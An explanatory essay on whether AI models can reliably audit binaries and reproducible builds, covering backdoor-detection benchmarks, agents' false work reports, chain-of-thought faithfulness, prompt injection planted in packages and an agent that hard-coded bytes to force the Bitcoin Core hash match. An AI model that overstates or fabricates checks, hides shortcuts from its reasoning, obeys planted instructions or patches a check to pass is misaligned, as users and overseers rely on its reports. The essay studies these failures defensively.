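Matching functions comes closer, but a match usually means only that two functions are similar enough to pair. A copy of adder2 that adds three would still pair with adder2 in the source, because no other function there is more similar. An unmatched function isn't necessarily suspicious, since compilers add start-up code and matching tools miss many matches.

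### Hidden backdoors in four servers

The lighttpd experiment by Grabowski and colleagues was part of a larger benchmark, BinaryAudit. They added backdoors by hand to four open-source network programs: lighttpd, the address and name server dnsmasq, the remote-login server Dropbear, and Sozu, which spreads web traffic across several machines. The models received Ghidra, Radare2 and other standard tools, along with stripped executables, which lack function names and debugging information, but they did not get the source.

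In most of the tasks, a model passes only if it gives the starting address of the function that contains the backdoor, so guessing correctly that a backdoor exists isn't enough. In a few tasks, the model gets three binaries and has to identify which ones have backdoors. Other tasks use clean files to measure false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original results, passing 49% of the backdoor tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 37%. Across all the models, 28% of verdicts on clean binaries were false alarms. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server ran the value of a cache setting as a shell command, but in the source, the server reads the value as a number and never runs it.

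Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to hide these backdoors and thought a skilled human could spot them without much trouble. Models detect fewer backdoors when the code is deliberately obfuscated.

### One backdoor found, another explained away

A function name helped Claude Opus 4.5 find the lighttpd backdoor. The binary still contained the name li_check_debug_header for the function that called popen to run shell commands, and the model commented that a "debug header" function calling popen was a classic backdoor pattern. An attacker could have removed this clue by giving the function a less revealing name.

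The dnsmasq backdoor was just as blunt. Computers joining a network send dnsmasq messages with numbered options, and the researchers added seven lines that ran the contents of option 224 as a shell command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the text /bin/sh in the file, traced it to the right function and saw the call that started the shell. But dnsmasq has a legitimate feature that runs a script when it assigns an address, and the model decided that the call belonged to that feature. It never checked where the command came from, so it missed that anyone on the network could send one in a message. It moved on to other functions and did not return.

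The model's familiarity with dnsmasq helped cause this mistake by suggesting an innocent explanation that a reader who had never heard of the program would not have had.

The miss was not typical of the model, which passed this task in two of three runs according to *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, a results page from Quesma, the company that publishes the benchmark. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5* shows that the older model passed every run, despite its lower overall score. The same model can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same file, and someone who has only one report can't tell whether its verdict is right.

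The altered versions of Dropbear had broken login checks, which leave no shell call to search for. Claude Opus 4.6 located the fault in two of three runs on each of two versions and in none on a third. It also failed five of its six runs on clean copies of Dropbear, where failing generally means reporting a backdoor that isn't there. GPT-5.2-Codex passed all six clean runs but missed the fault in all nine runs on altered versions, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh*. A broken check is a small change inside a function that belongs in the program, so function matching would also overlook this kind of change.

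### What a verdict is worth when backdoors are rare

Most software has no backdoor, and that strongly affects how much a verdict means. Let π be the share of binaries that contain a backdoor, d the share of those that the model flags, and f the share of clean binaries that it flags by mistake. Bayes's rule then gives

P(backdoor | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

P(backdoor | cleared) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

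The BinaryAudit leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, gives both rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro: 49% detection and 17% false alarms. Nobody knows the true value of π, but suppose it is 1 in 10,000. A model with these rates that examined a million binaries would produce these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 169,983 | 170,032 |
| Cleared | 51 | 829,917 | 829,968 |

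If 1 binary in 10,000 had a backdoor, only about 1 flagged binary in 3,500 would have one. A clean verdict would lower the risk to about 1 in 16,300, which hardly justifies running the check.

Better rates would help, but the two rates improve different things.

| Detection | False alarms | Chance that a flagged binary is backdoored | Chance that a cleared binary is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
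| 49% | 17% | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 16,300 |
| 99% | 17% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 830,000 |
| 49% | 0.001% | 83% | 1 in 19,600 |
| 99% | 0.001% | 91% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Fewer false alarms make a flag worth investigating but barely change the value of a clean verdict, which depends on the share of backdoors the model catches. If a model misses half of all backdoors, a clean verdict can at best halve the risk that a binary contains one, even if the model never raises a false alarm. Grabowski and colleagues say that practical malware detection needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%.

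The published rates are rough. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* lists 99 runs on 33 tasks, which works out to 28 successes in 57 backdoor runs and 4 false alarms in 24 clean ones. With so few clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors and had no false alarms in 24 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 12%. Showing that a rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean runs without a false alarm.

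The calculation also counts every failed backdoor run as a clean verdict. In some of those runs the model may instead have flagged the right file for the wrong reason, so a clean verdict may be somewhat stronger evidence that a binary has no backdoor than the table indicates.

A model's verdict is more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. Suppose a rebuild of the photo viewer has failed to match, and the reviewers put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates, a flag would raise that to 24% and a clean verdict would lower it to about 6%. Neither result would establish whether the binary has a backdoor, but either could help the reviewers decide which of several files to examine first.

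### Newer models

The models in BinaryAudit date from early 2026 or before, so 49% is not the limit for current models. Newer models have not always scored higher on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 passed only 18% of the backdoor tasks at its highest listed setting, far fewer than the older GPT-5.2-Codex.

A year earlier, tests in this field mostly covered single functions. *BINMETRIC* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-generation models with 1,000 questions, such as what a function did or which functions it called. Newer benchmarks use whole programs.

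*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes a test built from 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch and kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs average about 16,900 lines. Compiling them in various ways produced 262 binaries, each with six tasks. Some tasks require the model to decode files in an unknown format, and others require it to undo the effects of malware without damaging the user's data.

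| Model | Runs with a gradable result | All six tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% |

GPT-6 Astra has the fewest gradable results because it often refused the work on safety grounds. With the safeguards off and no budget limit, it solved 88.0% of the binaries per attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1%. Results improved particularly sharply on malware, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 of six tasks in its graded public runs, compared with 2.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.19 for Claude Fable 5.1.

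The strongest models also depend less on names like li_check_debug_header. Removing names from the binaries lowered the scores of the four weakest models in the study by 50% to 71%, but did not change GPT-6 Astra's score.

A model with these skills would very probably do much better on BinaryAudit's backdoors. Its false alarm rate is harder to guess. Every binary in the newer test contains something to find, and what to look for is roughly known in advance, whereas an auditor usually receives a clean file and has to recognize that it is clean. Given four attempts at each binary, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of them at least once, but on 69 binaries only some attempts succeeded. Spence and colleagues point out that in practice someone has to pick out the correct attempt without the test's answer key.

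Familiar programs are much easier. When the researchers changed about 200 lines of a public compression program, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight compiled versions for about $2 each. A private compression program of realistic size cost about $31 per version, and the model failed on one. Most software with a public source is similarly familiar, which should speed up an audit but also gives the model more innocent explanations like the one it found for dnsmasq.

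#### Following code from one function to another

Claude missed the dnsmasq backdoor because it didn't trace a command back to its origin. *ICALL-BENCH* (Yao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill. Programs often look up which function to call while they are running, as when a photo viewer chooses a decoder for the type of image. The disassembly shows only a call to whatever address is in a register, so finding the possible destinations means tracing values through other functions. An auditor who misses a destination could mistake a working backdoor for code that never runs.

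The researchers took 50 real C and C++ programs, averaging 941 functions, and compiled each twice, with and without optimization. They recorded which calls happened during long automated tests. They also added calls and functions, including decoys that nothing calls. A model passed a program only if it found every recorded destination, avoided the decoys and named no extra destinations for the added calls.

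Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of the binaries and GPT-5.6 Sol 72%, while the weakest of the five models passed 23%. BinDSA, a conventional analysis tool, passed none. The true rates may be lower, because the automated tests can't reveal every possible destination. Claude Opus 5 made mistakes at 742 calls in the 19% of binaries it failed. All the models did worse on programs with more of these calls, which gave them more chances for error. An auditor who has to account for a whole file also has more chances for error when the file contains more of these calls.

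#### A backdoor that antivirus programs missed

Evidence from real malware is encouraging but anecdotal. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* reports on Project Ire, an agent that classifies software as malicious or benign. On 28 May 2026, only one of 72 antivirus products flagged a Windows file that Ire, working from the file alone, judged malicious. Ire also described how the file installed itself and communicated with its operators. Microsoft's researchers had picked the file because it behaved like a known family of backdoors, so the case shows that Ire can recognize such a file but doesn't show how often it does.

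One function in the file had a name suggesting that it removed a network driver, but its code made the malware start when the user logged in. Ire noted the name without claiming that the program intercepted network traffic. Microsoft warns that suggestive text inside a file, which the file's writer chooses, can steer a model's verdict.

### Matching machine code to source functions

Companies match binary functions to source functions mainly to find out which open-source libraries a program contains. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching*, present a tool for this named BScout. It works as follows:

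1. Ghidra decompiles the binary, and another program splits the available source code into functions.
2. A model converts each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its training gives a compiled function and its source similar embeddings. For each binary function, BScout keeps up to ten source functions whose similarity is at least 0.7.
3. A language model reads these candidates and picks one or rejects them all.
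4. BScout fills gaps by position. Functions from one source file usually end up close together in the binary, so if the neighbours of an unmatched function come from a particular file, the language model gets candidates from that file too.
5. Further checks remove matches that don't fit their surroundings.

In one case, the language model matched a function from Transmission, a file-sharing program, to one from LMMS, a music program, because both compared two items. BScout rejected the match because LMMS was the wrong project. It then searched the file containing the neighbouring functions and found the right function, which had ranked twentieth in the original search.

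In the table below, precision is the share of reported matches that were correct. Recall is the share of all the functions for which BScout found the correct match.

| Programs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Small command-line tools | 71.8% | 84.7% |
| Ten large programs with names | 93.1% | 48.9% |
| Ten large programs, stripped | 85.5% | 30.0% |

On large stripped programs, BScout beat the older tool BinaryAI, which had 53.5% precision and 10.3% recall. But BScout still found no match for more than 43,000 of the 67,127 functions, and about 3,400 of its 23,528 matches were wrong. None of these functions was malicious. If an intruder had added a malicious one, it would have been lost among the unmatched functions or, worse, received a plausible false match.

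#### The effect of inlining

Part of the difficulty is inlining, in which the compiler copies one function's code into another. In the large stripped programs, 34% of the binary functions contained code from more than one source function.

The photo editor darktable draws a grid that divides a picture into thirds. In its source, a short function calls a second function, which works out where the lines go and calls a third function four times to draw them. The compiler merged all three, so the binary has a single function with four copies of the line-drawing code. This merged function doesn't look much like the first source function and looks only partly like the other two.

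BScout's training accounts for such mixtures, but its final report pairs each binary function with only one source function. For darktable's grid, even a correct match would leave code from two other functions unexplained. A few instructions added by an intruder can look much like code the compiler has copied in, so an auditor has to trace every part of the merged function to its source to tell them apart.

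An auditor could probably do better than BScout did. BScout had to search the code of more than a hundred other projects, whereas an auditor knows which source the publisher claims. It also used a small language model with reasoning mode off, which cost about $5 per large stripped program. Stronger models would probably find more matches. But identifying the nearest source function, however reliably, doesn't show that the machine code does only what that function says.

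### What the source adds

With the source, a model can check whether code should be in the binary at all, rather than having to decide whether it looks malicious. In the dnsmasq case, the model could have checked its innocent explanation against the published source, which would have shown where the program runs its scripts and that it does nothing with option 224.

The model can also compile the claimed source with debugging information, which records the source lines that each stretch of machine code came from. It can then compare the resulting functions with those in the binary and concentrate on the ones that differ. This avoids much of the problem with inlining if the compiler and settings are close to the publisher's.

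*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, the NYU-led study that examined the xz backdoor, gives some idea of how much a reference helps, though its reference was an earlier clean binary rather than the source. The study added three kinds of malware to six open-source projects and had models judge 392 pairs of consecutive versions. GPT-5 mini, given only the changed functions, detected 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

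That 98% would not hold in ordinary use, because three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. The figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. If 1 in 10,000 updates were malicious, about 1 in 600 flagged updates would be malicious. That is several times better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1 in 3,500, although the two tests used different programs and malware.

Access to source code can also mislead a model. In a second version of their test, Yao and colleagues let the models run the programs and use the internet, where they could find the public source. That source lacked the functions the researchers had added. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash's pass rate rose by 11 percentage points, Claude Opus 5's hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 10 points. In many of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol worked mainly on rebuilding or interpreting the source and examined the binary less.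 In several of Claude Opus 5's runs, differences between the source and the binary led it to wrong conclusions about what the binary did. An auditor who uses a model to check a publisher's claim faces the same risk, because a model that relies on the source to interpret the binary assumes that the two match, which is what it was asked to check.

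## The model's own report as evidence

Suppose an auditor model checks a photo viewer and writes, "I rebuilt the package and the hashes match." Anyone who installs the viewer because of that sentence is trusting that the model ran a build and a hashing program, that it read their output correctly, and that the output supports the conclusion that the download matches its claimed source. If the model also wrote out its reasoning, they are trusting that this text shows what led to the verdict. A reader can't tell from the model's sentence alone which of these claims are true.

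### Whether the command ran

Models have reported running programs they had no way to run. In April 2025, the research group Transluce described tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro.

An auditor model normally has tools, but it may describe using one without calling it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked several older models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it would write that it was going to call a tool and then never produce a valid call. Telling models that tools were expensive also led them to make fewer calls, even on tasks they could hardly do without one. An operator who tells an auditor to limit its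 tool use may therefore get fewer of the checks the audit needs.

The best recent evidence on false reports comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers against the records of what the agents had done. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported.

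That is not the rate at which agents invent checks. The researchers separately sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, to see what kinds of false claims agents make. Some claims fit more than one category.

| What was wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
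| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent created four files and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" while the old version was still running |

Only 13 of the 339 false claims misstated what the agent had done or when, and another 21 misstated the result of a check. Most of the false claims accompanied real work. But the sample contains only errors that a user noticed, and a user who reads that a check passed and later has no trouble with the program has little reason to ask whether the check took place.

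Other studies don't supply the missing rate. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, confirmed 13 reports in which the agent overstated what it had completed. In one, the agent first said that both functions were implemented, then mentioned that its own tests had failed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers eight models, but most claims that something had passed verification remained unaudited or unresolved, so it gives no overall rate.

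Some of these false claims may be honest mistakes. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, counts a false report as deceptive only if the record shows that the agent knew about a failure or a skipped check and claimed otherwise. The distinction matters to whoever trains the model, but the user of the photo viewer is at equal risk either way.

At any given error rate, a reported match is also weaker evidence where fewer rebuilds really match. Suppose a hypothetical model reports every true match, but also writes "the hashes match" after 5% of the rebuilds whose hashes differ. In Debian, where 97.2% of packages for ordinary PCs reproduce, about 1 reported match in 700 would be false. On PyPI, where automatic tools reproduce roughly one release in ten, 31% of reported matches would be false.

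Getting a package to build can be hard. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on packages that compiled on one type of processor but not another. A repair counted only if a separate build service could rebuild the package. GPT-5 did best, repairing 63.19% of the packages in its most successful setting. Newer models would probably do better, but an honest auditor will still sometimes have to report that it couldn't complete the rebuild.

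### Hashing without tools

A model can include a hash in its report without running anything, and the hash may even be correct. A reader may still take the hash as proof that a program ran.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested how well a model can work through a hash by itself. They used MD5, an older hash function, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. MD5 divides a file into 64-byte blocks and puts each block through 64 rounds of arithmetic that update four numbers. In the basic version of the test, tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to call them in the right order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next. A single block takes 196 calls.

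With one hosting provider, the model produced a hash in 34 runs, and 21 of those hashes were correct. Another 71 runs produced no hash, though some of these were development runs that the researchers aborted. With a second provider, the same model finished only twice and was wrong both times. The 13 wrong hashes from the first provider look no different from the correct ones, since every hash looks like random digits.

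Small error rates are enough to cause this, and the same is true for an auditor that has to judge 5,000 functions. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting all 196 steps right is about 14%. A 62% chance requires about 99.76% accuracy per step. The tools never caused the model's failures. Its usual error was to put the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. In seven long runs, it skipped rounds 40 to 47 and continued from round 48. An auditor could also skip a stretch of similar functions without mentioning it.

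SHA-256 uses 64 rounds for each 64-byte block, or one round per byte. Hashing a 30-megabyte photo viewer therefore takes about 30 million rounds. Even a model that made one error per million rounds would have about one chance in ten trillion of getting the hash right.

If a report gives the correct hash of the download, the model must therefore have got it from a program or from some other text. It may have read the hash on the company's release page. If it then gives that value for both the download and the rebuild, its report, like the lazy rebuilder's, will be identical to one based on a real build.

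### Misread output and unsupported conclusions

A model can run a real check and still misread the result. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code formatting, and kept only the summary line of its output. The line showed how many files had been checked and that no fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print the same summary when it has found problems, and a later check revealed a formatting error.

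Sometimes the model reads everything correctly and the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose the auditor runs these two commands:

```
make > build.log 2>&1
sha256sum out/photo-viewer download/photo-viewer
```

The first command builds the viewer and sends all messages to a log file. The second prints the hashes of two files, and it runs even if the build fails. If the build fails and the company's source archive included a ready-made copy of the viewer in the out folder, the hashes will match because both files came from the company. The model did run a build command, and the hashes do match. To find the mistake, someone has to open build.log or notice that the viewer in the out folder is older than the build.

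Yang and colleagues found real cases with the same structure. The agent that called its fix "deployed and healthy" had seen a real success message, but the message named an older commit. Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for its host program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the program should start normally, but it hung as before when the user tried it.

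In 56 of the 339 withdrawn claims, the agent had treated a real intermediate result as proof of something further. Claude made a similar mistake when it judged the dnsmasq backdoor. A log of every command would have let a reviewer see which step Claude had skipped, though it would not have prevented the mistake.

### Whether the reasoning shows what produced the verdict

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. To an auditor, this text looks like a human expert's working notes. Its value as evidence depends on whether the model reached its verdict the way the text describes.

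One way to test a model's report is to influence its answer and see whether it mentions the influence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are old, but a similar failure in an auditor would be easy to miss. The model might clear the photo viewer because a comment in the package called it "audited", and then write a page about its functions without mentioning the comment.

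Written reasoning can still be very useful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, found that a second model caught cheating in coding tasks far more effectively when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. On a long calculation, at least, a model also uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, not only to explain it afterwards. In the MD5 experiment, the model could no longer finish when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from what it could see at each step.

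Training can weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its behaviour, as Google found. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalised shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Google meant to penalise what the model did, but by mistake also penalised what it wrote in its reasoning.

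A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training favours whatever raises the score. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible, it kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

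The run was small and not part of any production model. At the end of it, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for making this kind of mistake more than once. A model's reasoning can also become misleading without a penalty on the reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with a common penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

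There may also be less reasoning to read. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra does less of its thinking in visible text than earlier models.

An auditor's reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A reviewer who reads "the build failed, but I'll report a match" has good reason to distrust the reported match, but still needs to inspect the build even if the reasoning describes a careful rebuild.

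### Text in the package that addresses the auditor

A binary contains machine code and also text, such as error messages, file names and licence notices, and a source package contains far more text. An auditor model has to read some of this text, which it receives in the same form as its instructions. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that inside a language model, tool definitions and the content of a conversation are both sequences of tokens, the units in which models process text. A sentence in the package can therefore act as an instruction to the auditor, which security researchers call prompt injection.

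In June 2025, the security firm Check Point reported a malware sample that contained instructions for AI analysis tools to declare the file clean. The instructions failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point tested. The malware looked like an unfinished prototype.

Measured success rates vary widely with the defences. Zhou cites Nemotron-AIQ, a collection of recorded attacks on AI agents, in which two kinds of planted content succeeded in every trial against undefended agents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that in one demanding test, single attempts succeeded about 5% of the time and attackers allowed ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. That model is now a year old and current ones may resist better, but an attacker who has rehearsed in private needs to succeed only once.

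A model that followed an instruction planted in the file could describe a rebuild it never ran, quote the published hash and recommend the package, and its report would look like any other. Planted instructions don't affect a hashing program this way, because it processes all text in the file as bytes.

### Does a second opinion help?

One safeguard is to ask two models and reject the package if either flags it. Suppose each model misses 20% of tampered packages. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but if they always miss the same packages, both will miss 20%, the same as one model alone.

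For cases in between, let m be the share that each auditor misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation ρ | Tampered packages that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

The second auditor also raises false alarms. If each auditor wrongly flags 5% of clean packages, rejecting every package that either one flags will reject between 5% and 10% of clean packages.

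Different models make some of the same errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made the models. The 60% figure leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it isn't a value for ρ.

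Sun, Gheyi and Assunção's comparison of contest programs is closer to an auditor's task. In that study, adding answers from two other companies' models would have left nearly a third of o4-mini's repeated errors uncorrected, although some of those cases had incorrect labels.

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for models auditing tampered binaries. It could well be higher than in ordinary tests, because an attacker can look for a way to hide the tampering from several popular models.

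A model's check of its own work is even less independent. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined incorrect engineering simulations that AI agents had written, tested and submitted. In 71 of these (28.5%), the program and the agent's calculations for checking it shared an error or untested assumption. An auditor will make the same kind of mistake if it misidentifies the source revision and then checks its rebuild against that revision.

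A second model is more useful when it reads the record of the work instead of judging the package again. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the commands and output that preceded it. GPT-6 Astra caught 59.71% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 86.98% when given a procedure based on the researchers' list of common errors. With the procedure, 90.93% of its alarms were correct. One false alarm was about a file that npm creates automatically. The detector questioned it because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards.

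The detector still missed about one false claim in eight. It also can't detect when the record itself is misleading, for example because an infected tool printed it.

### Human auditors and replayed logs

A human auditor can also write "I rebuilt the package and the hashes match" without having done it properly. People rely on checks that nobody has made. One packager, for example, assumed that others' tools would catch a tampered xz archive. Careful researchers also disagree. When two members of Yang's team sorted the same claims into types, their agreement averaged 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

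Fixed programs can also misreport, usually because a person made a mistake. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), AI verifiers wrote tests for software that other agents had built. The researchers initially counted 323 of those tests as invalid, but 282 of them were counted that way because the researchers' own testing program couldn't run tests written in one common style. They could correct the fault and rescore the saved evidence without running any model again.

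Models are also improving quickly, and some cheat much less than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results from a tracker run by the safety firm Gray Swan, which put models through 25 scenarios that offered chances to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator can therefore reduce the risk of cheating by choosing the auditor carefully. But the test doesn't measure whether a model's reports are accurate, and even an honest model can misread a log.

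The best answer to doubts about a model's report is that other people can check it. If the software around the model records every command, another person can repeat a reproducible build and hash the result again. A human expert's impressions are much harder to check.

Replaying the model is less exact than replaying its commands. Zhou compared repeated runs of nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they reproduced their own output. Replays can still help to show that the declared model did the work. If a substitute would fail each check with probability ε, it passes n independent checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After n passes, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that

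ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 checks, that limit is about 3%. Zhou also proves that one agent whose work can't be verified breaks the chain of verification for every agent after it. If the auditor handed the rebuild to a helper and received only a summary, replaying the auditor's run won't show whether the helper built anything.

Even a perfect replay of the model shows only that it gives the same answer to the same input, and that answer may be wrong. Running the build again tests whether the hashes match.

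## Which checks must stay outside the model

If a model tries a hundred ways of rebuilding the photo viewer, the 99 wrong attempts do no harm as long as a fixed program compares each result with the download. Finding the right commit, compiler version and settings takes skill, but the program only has to compare two hashes. An operator can therefore let a model search freely if a fixed program can check the result with little computation, and if the outcome of that check reaches the decision without passing through the model. A check that meets the second condition is an outside check.

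Using a fixed program is not enough by itself. If the model runs a hashing program and the installer acts on its report, the installer still depends on the model's word. If the installer hashes the files itself, the report no longer matters. A rule for installing software could look like this:

```
install = hash_matches
          and provenance_valid
          and builder_expected
          and confirmations >= 2
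          and not model_objects
```

The model appears only in the last line, where it can block an installation but can't approve one. An attacker who fools the model can only keep it from blocking the installation.

Kim and Ailamaki (2026), in *Confining Nondeterminism*, propose a similar division for AI agents that do scientific research. They worry that an agent could report 94% accuracy when no evaluation ran. In their design, the model edits a project's plan, and a separate engine carries it out without calling the model. A number enters the project's record only if the engine computed it. They compare the model to a database's query optimizer, which chooses how to compute an answer. A bad choice makes the query slower but doesn't change the answer. The paper is a design proposal, and prototype results are still to come.

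The comparison breaks down if the model can influence what the check measures, which is what happened with Bitcoin Core in May 2026.

### The Bitcoin Core match

The developers of Bitcoin Core, the most widely used program for taking part in the Bitcoin network, build its releases with Guix. Kaburu's *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide* explains that volunteers repeat the build from the same source tag and compare SHA-256 hashes. Because they all use Guix's toolchain, they share any fault in it. A developer known as 0xB10C wanted to know whether Nix, which has different packages, patches and starting binaries, could produce exactly the same file.

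In *Matching Hashes*, 0xB10C (2026) describes this as a three-year-old side project that had stalled. In May, 0xB10C gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a virtual machine with Nix installed. The goal was a Nix-built program whose hash matched the official release of version 31.0 for 64-bit Linux PCs. The agent started with the project's repository. 0xB10C later added the Bitcoin Core source, the log of the Guix build, a directory of dependencies that Guix had compiled, and the Guix source code.

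While 0xB10C was away for the weekend, the agent received an automatic instruction every two hours to continue, and to try a different problem if it was stuck. It used about a week and a half's worth of a Claude Pro subscription's allowance to produce a file with the same hash as the release.

The agent had also made around 80 commits, which 0xB10C had not reviewed. In the end result, it had worked around some problems by hard-coding replacement bytes, including some in the notes that glibc, the standard C library, adds to a program file, and a checksum in a debugging section. At one point the agent wrote, "This is a multi-day refactor - I'm not going to do it", and started on a workaround.

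0xB10C concludes that Bitcoin Core's build is deterministic enough for an independently built toolchain to produce the same binary, and that Guix could become one of several systems whose agreement people rely on. This would be valuable because it would remove much of what the present volunteers have in common. But the hash alone doesn't show that an independent toolchain can produce the same binary, because Nix's build got some bytes wrong and they were replaced. The correct bytes probably came from Guix's output or from the release, which anyone can download.

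Suppose an intruder had changed one instruction in the release, as when 02 becomes 03 in adder2. An agent trying to match the release's hash would find that its build differed by one byte. It might mistake this for another toolchain quirk and add a step to the Nix recipe that replaces the byte. The hashes would then match because the recipe would reproduce the intruder's change.

One way to measure the strength of a match is to compare how likely it is when the release B follows from the source S and when somebody has altered B:

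R = P(match | B follows from S) / P(match | B altered)

If R is 1, the match is worthless as evidence. The percentages below are invented.

| Build | Match if B follows from S | Match if B altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't copy from the release | 97% | 0.1% | 970 |
| Agent patches any remaining differences | 90% | 80% | about 1.1 |
| Copies the whole release | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A more skilful agent makes the middle row worse, because it will reach the hash whether or not the release is honest.

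The Bitcoin match may be much stronger evidence than that row suggests. The replacements that 0xB10C noticed covered only a few bytes, in places that don't normally contain instructions. If a reviewer confirmed that there were no other replacements, and that the final build compiled its own dependencies instead of using Guix's, then Nix would have produced nearly the whole program from source. That review, more than the matching hash, would show that the two builds were independent. Anyone can do it, because the recipe is public and runs with a few commands.

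### Keeping the target out of the build

A matching hash is evidence only if the build could not have copied from the target binary. To enforce this, the checker has to control the build's inputs, exclude the target binary from them, and have someone review the build recipe.

Nix controls many of a build's inputs. *Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nix builds each package in a sandbox that is almost empty apart from the dependencies the recipe declares. The build can't use the network unless the recipe gives the hash of each download in advance. Yocto Project's *Build Process Security* describes a similar policy for a system that builds Linux for devices, with checksums for source archives and fixed revisions for Git repositories, but warns that some influences on a build go unverified. For builds that use the network, Suozzo's *Trust Nothing, Trace Everything*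 describes a proxy in Google's oss-rebuild that detects hidden downloads.

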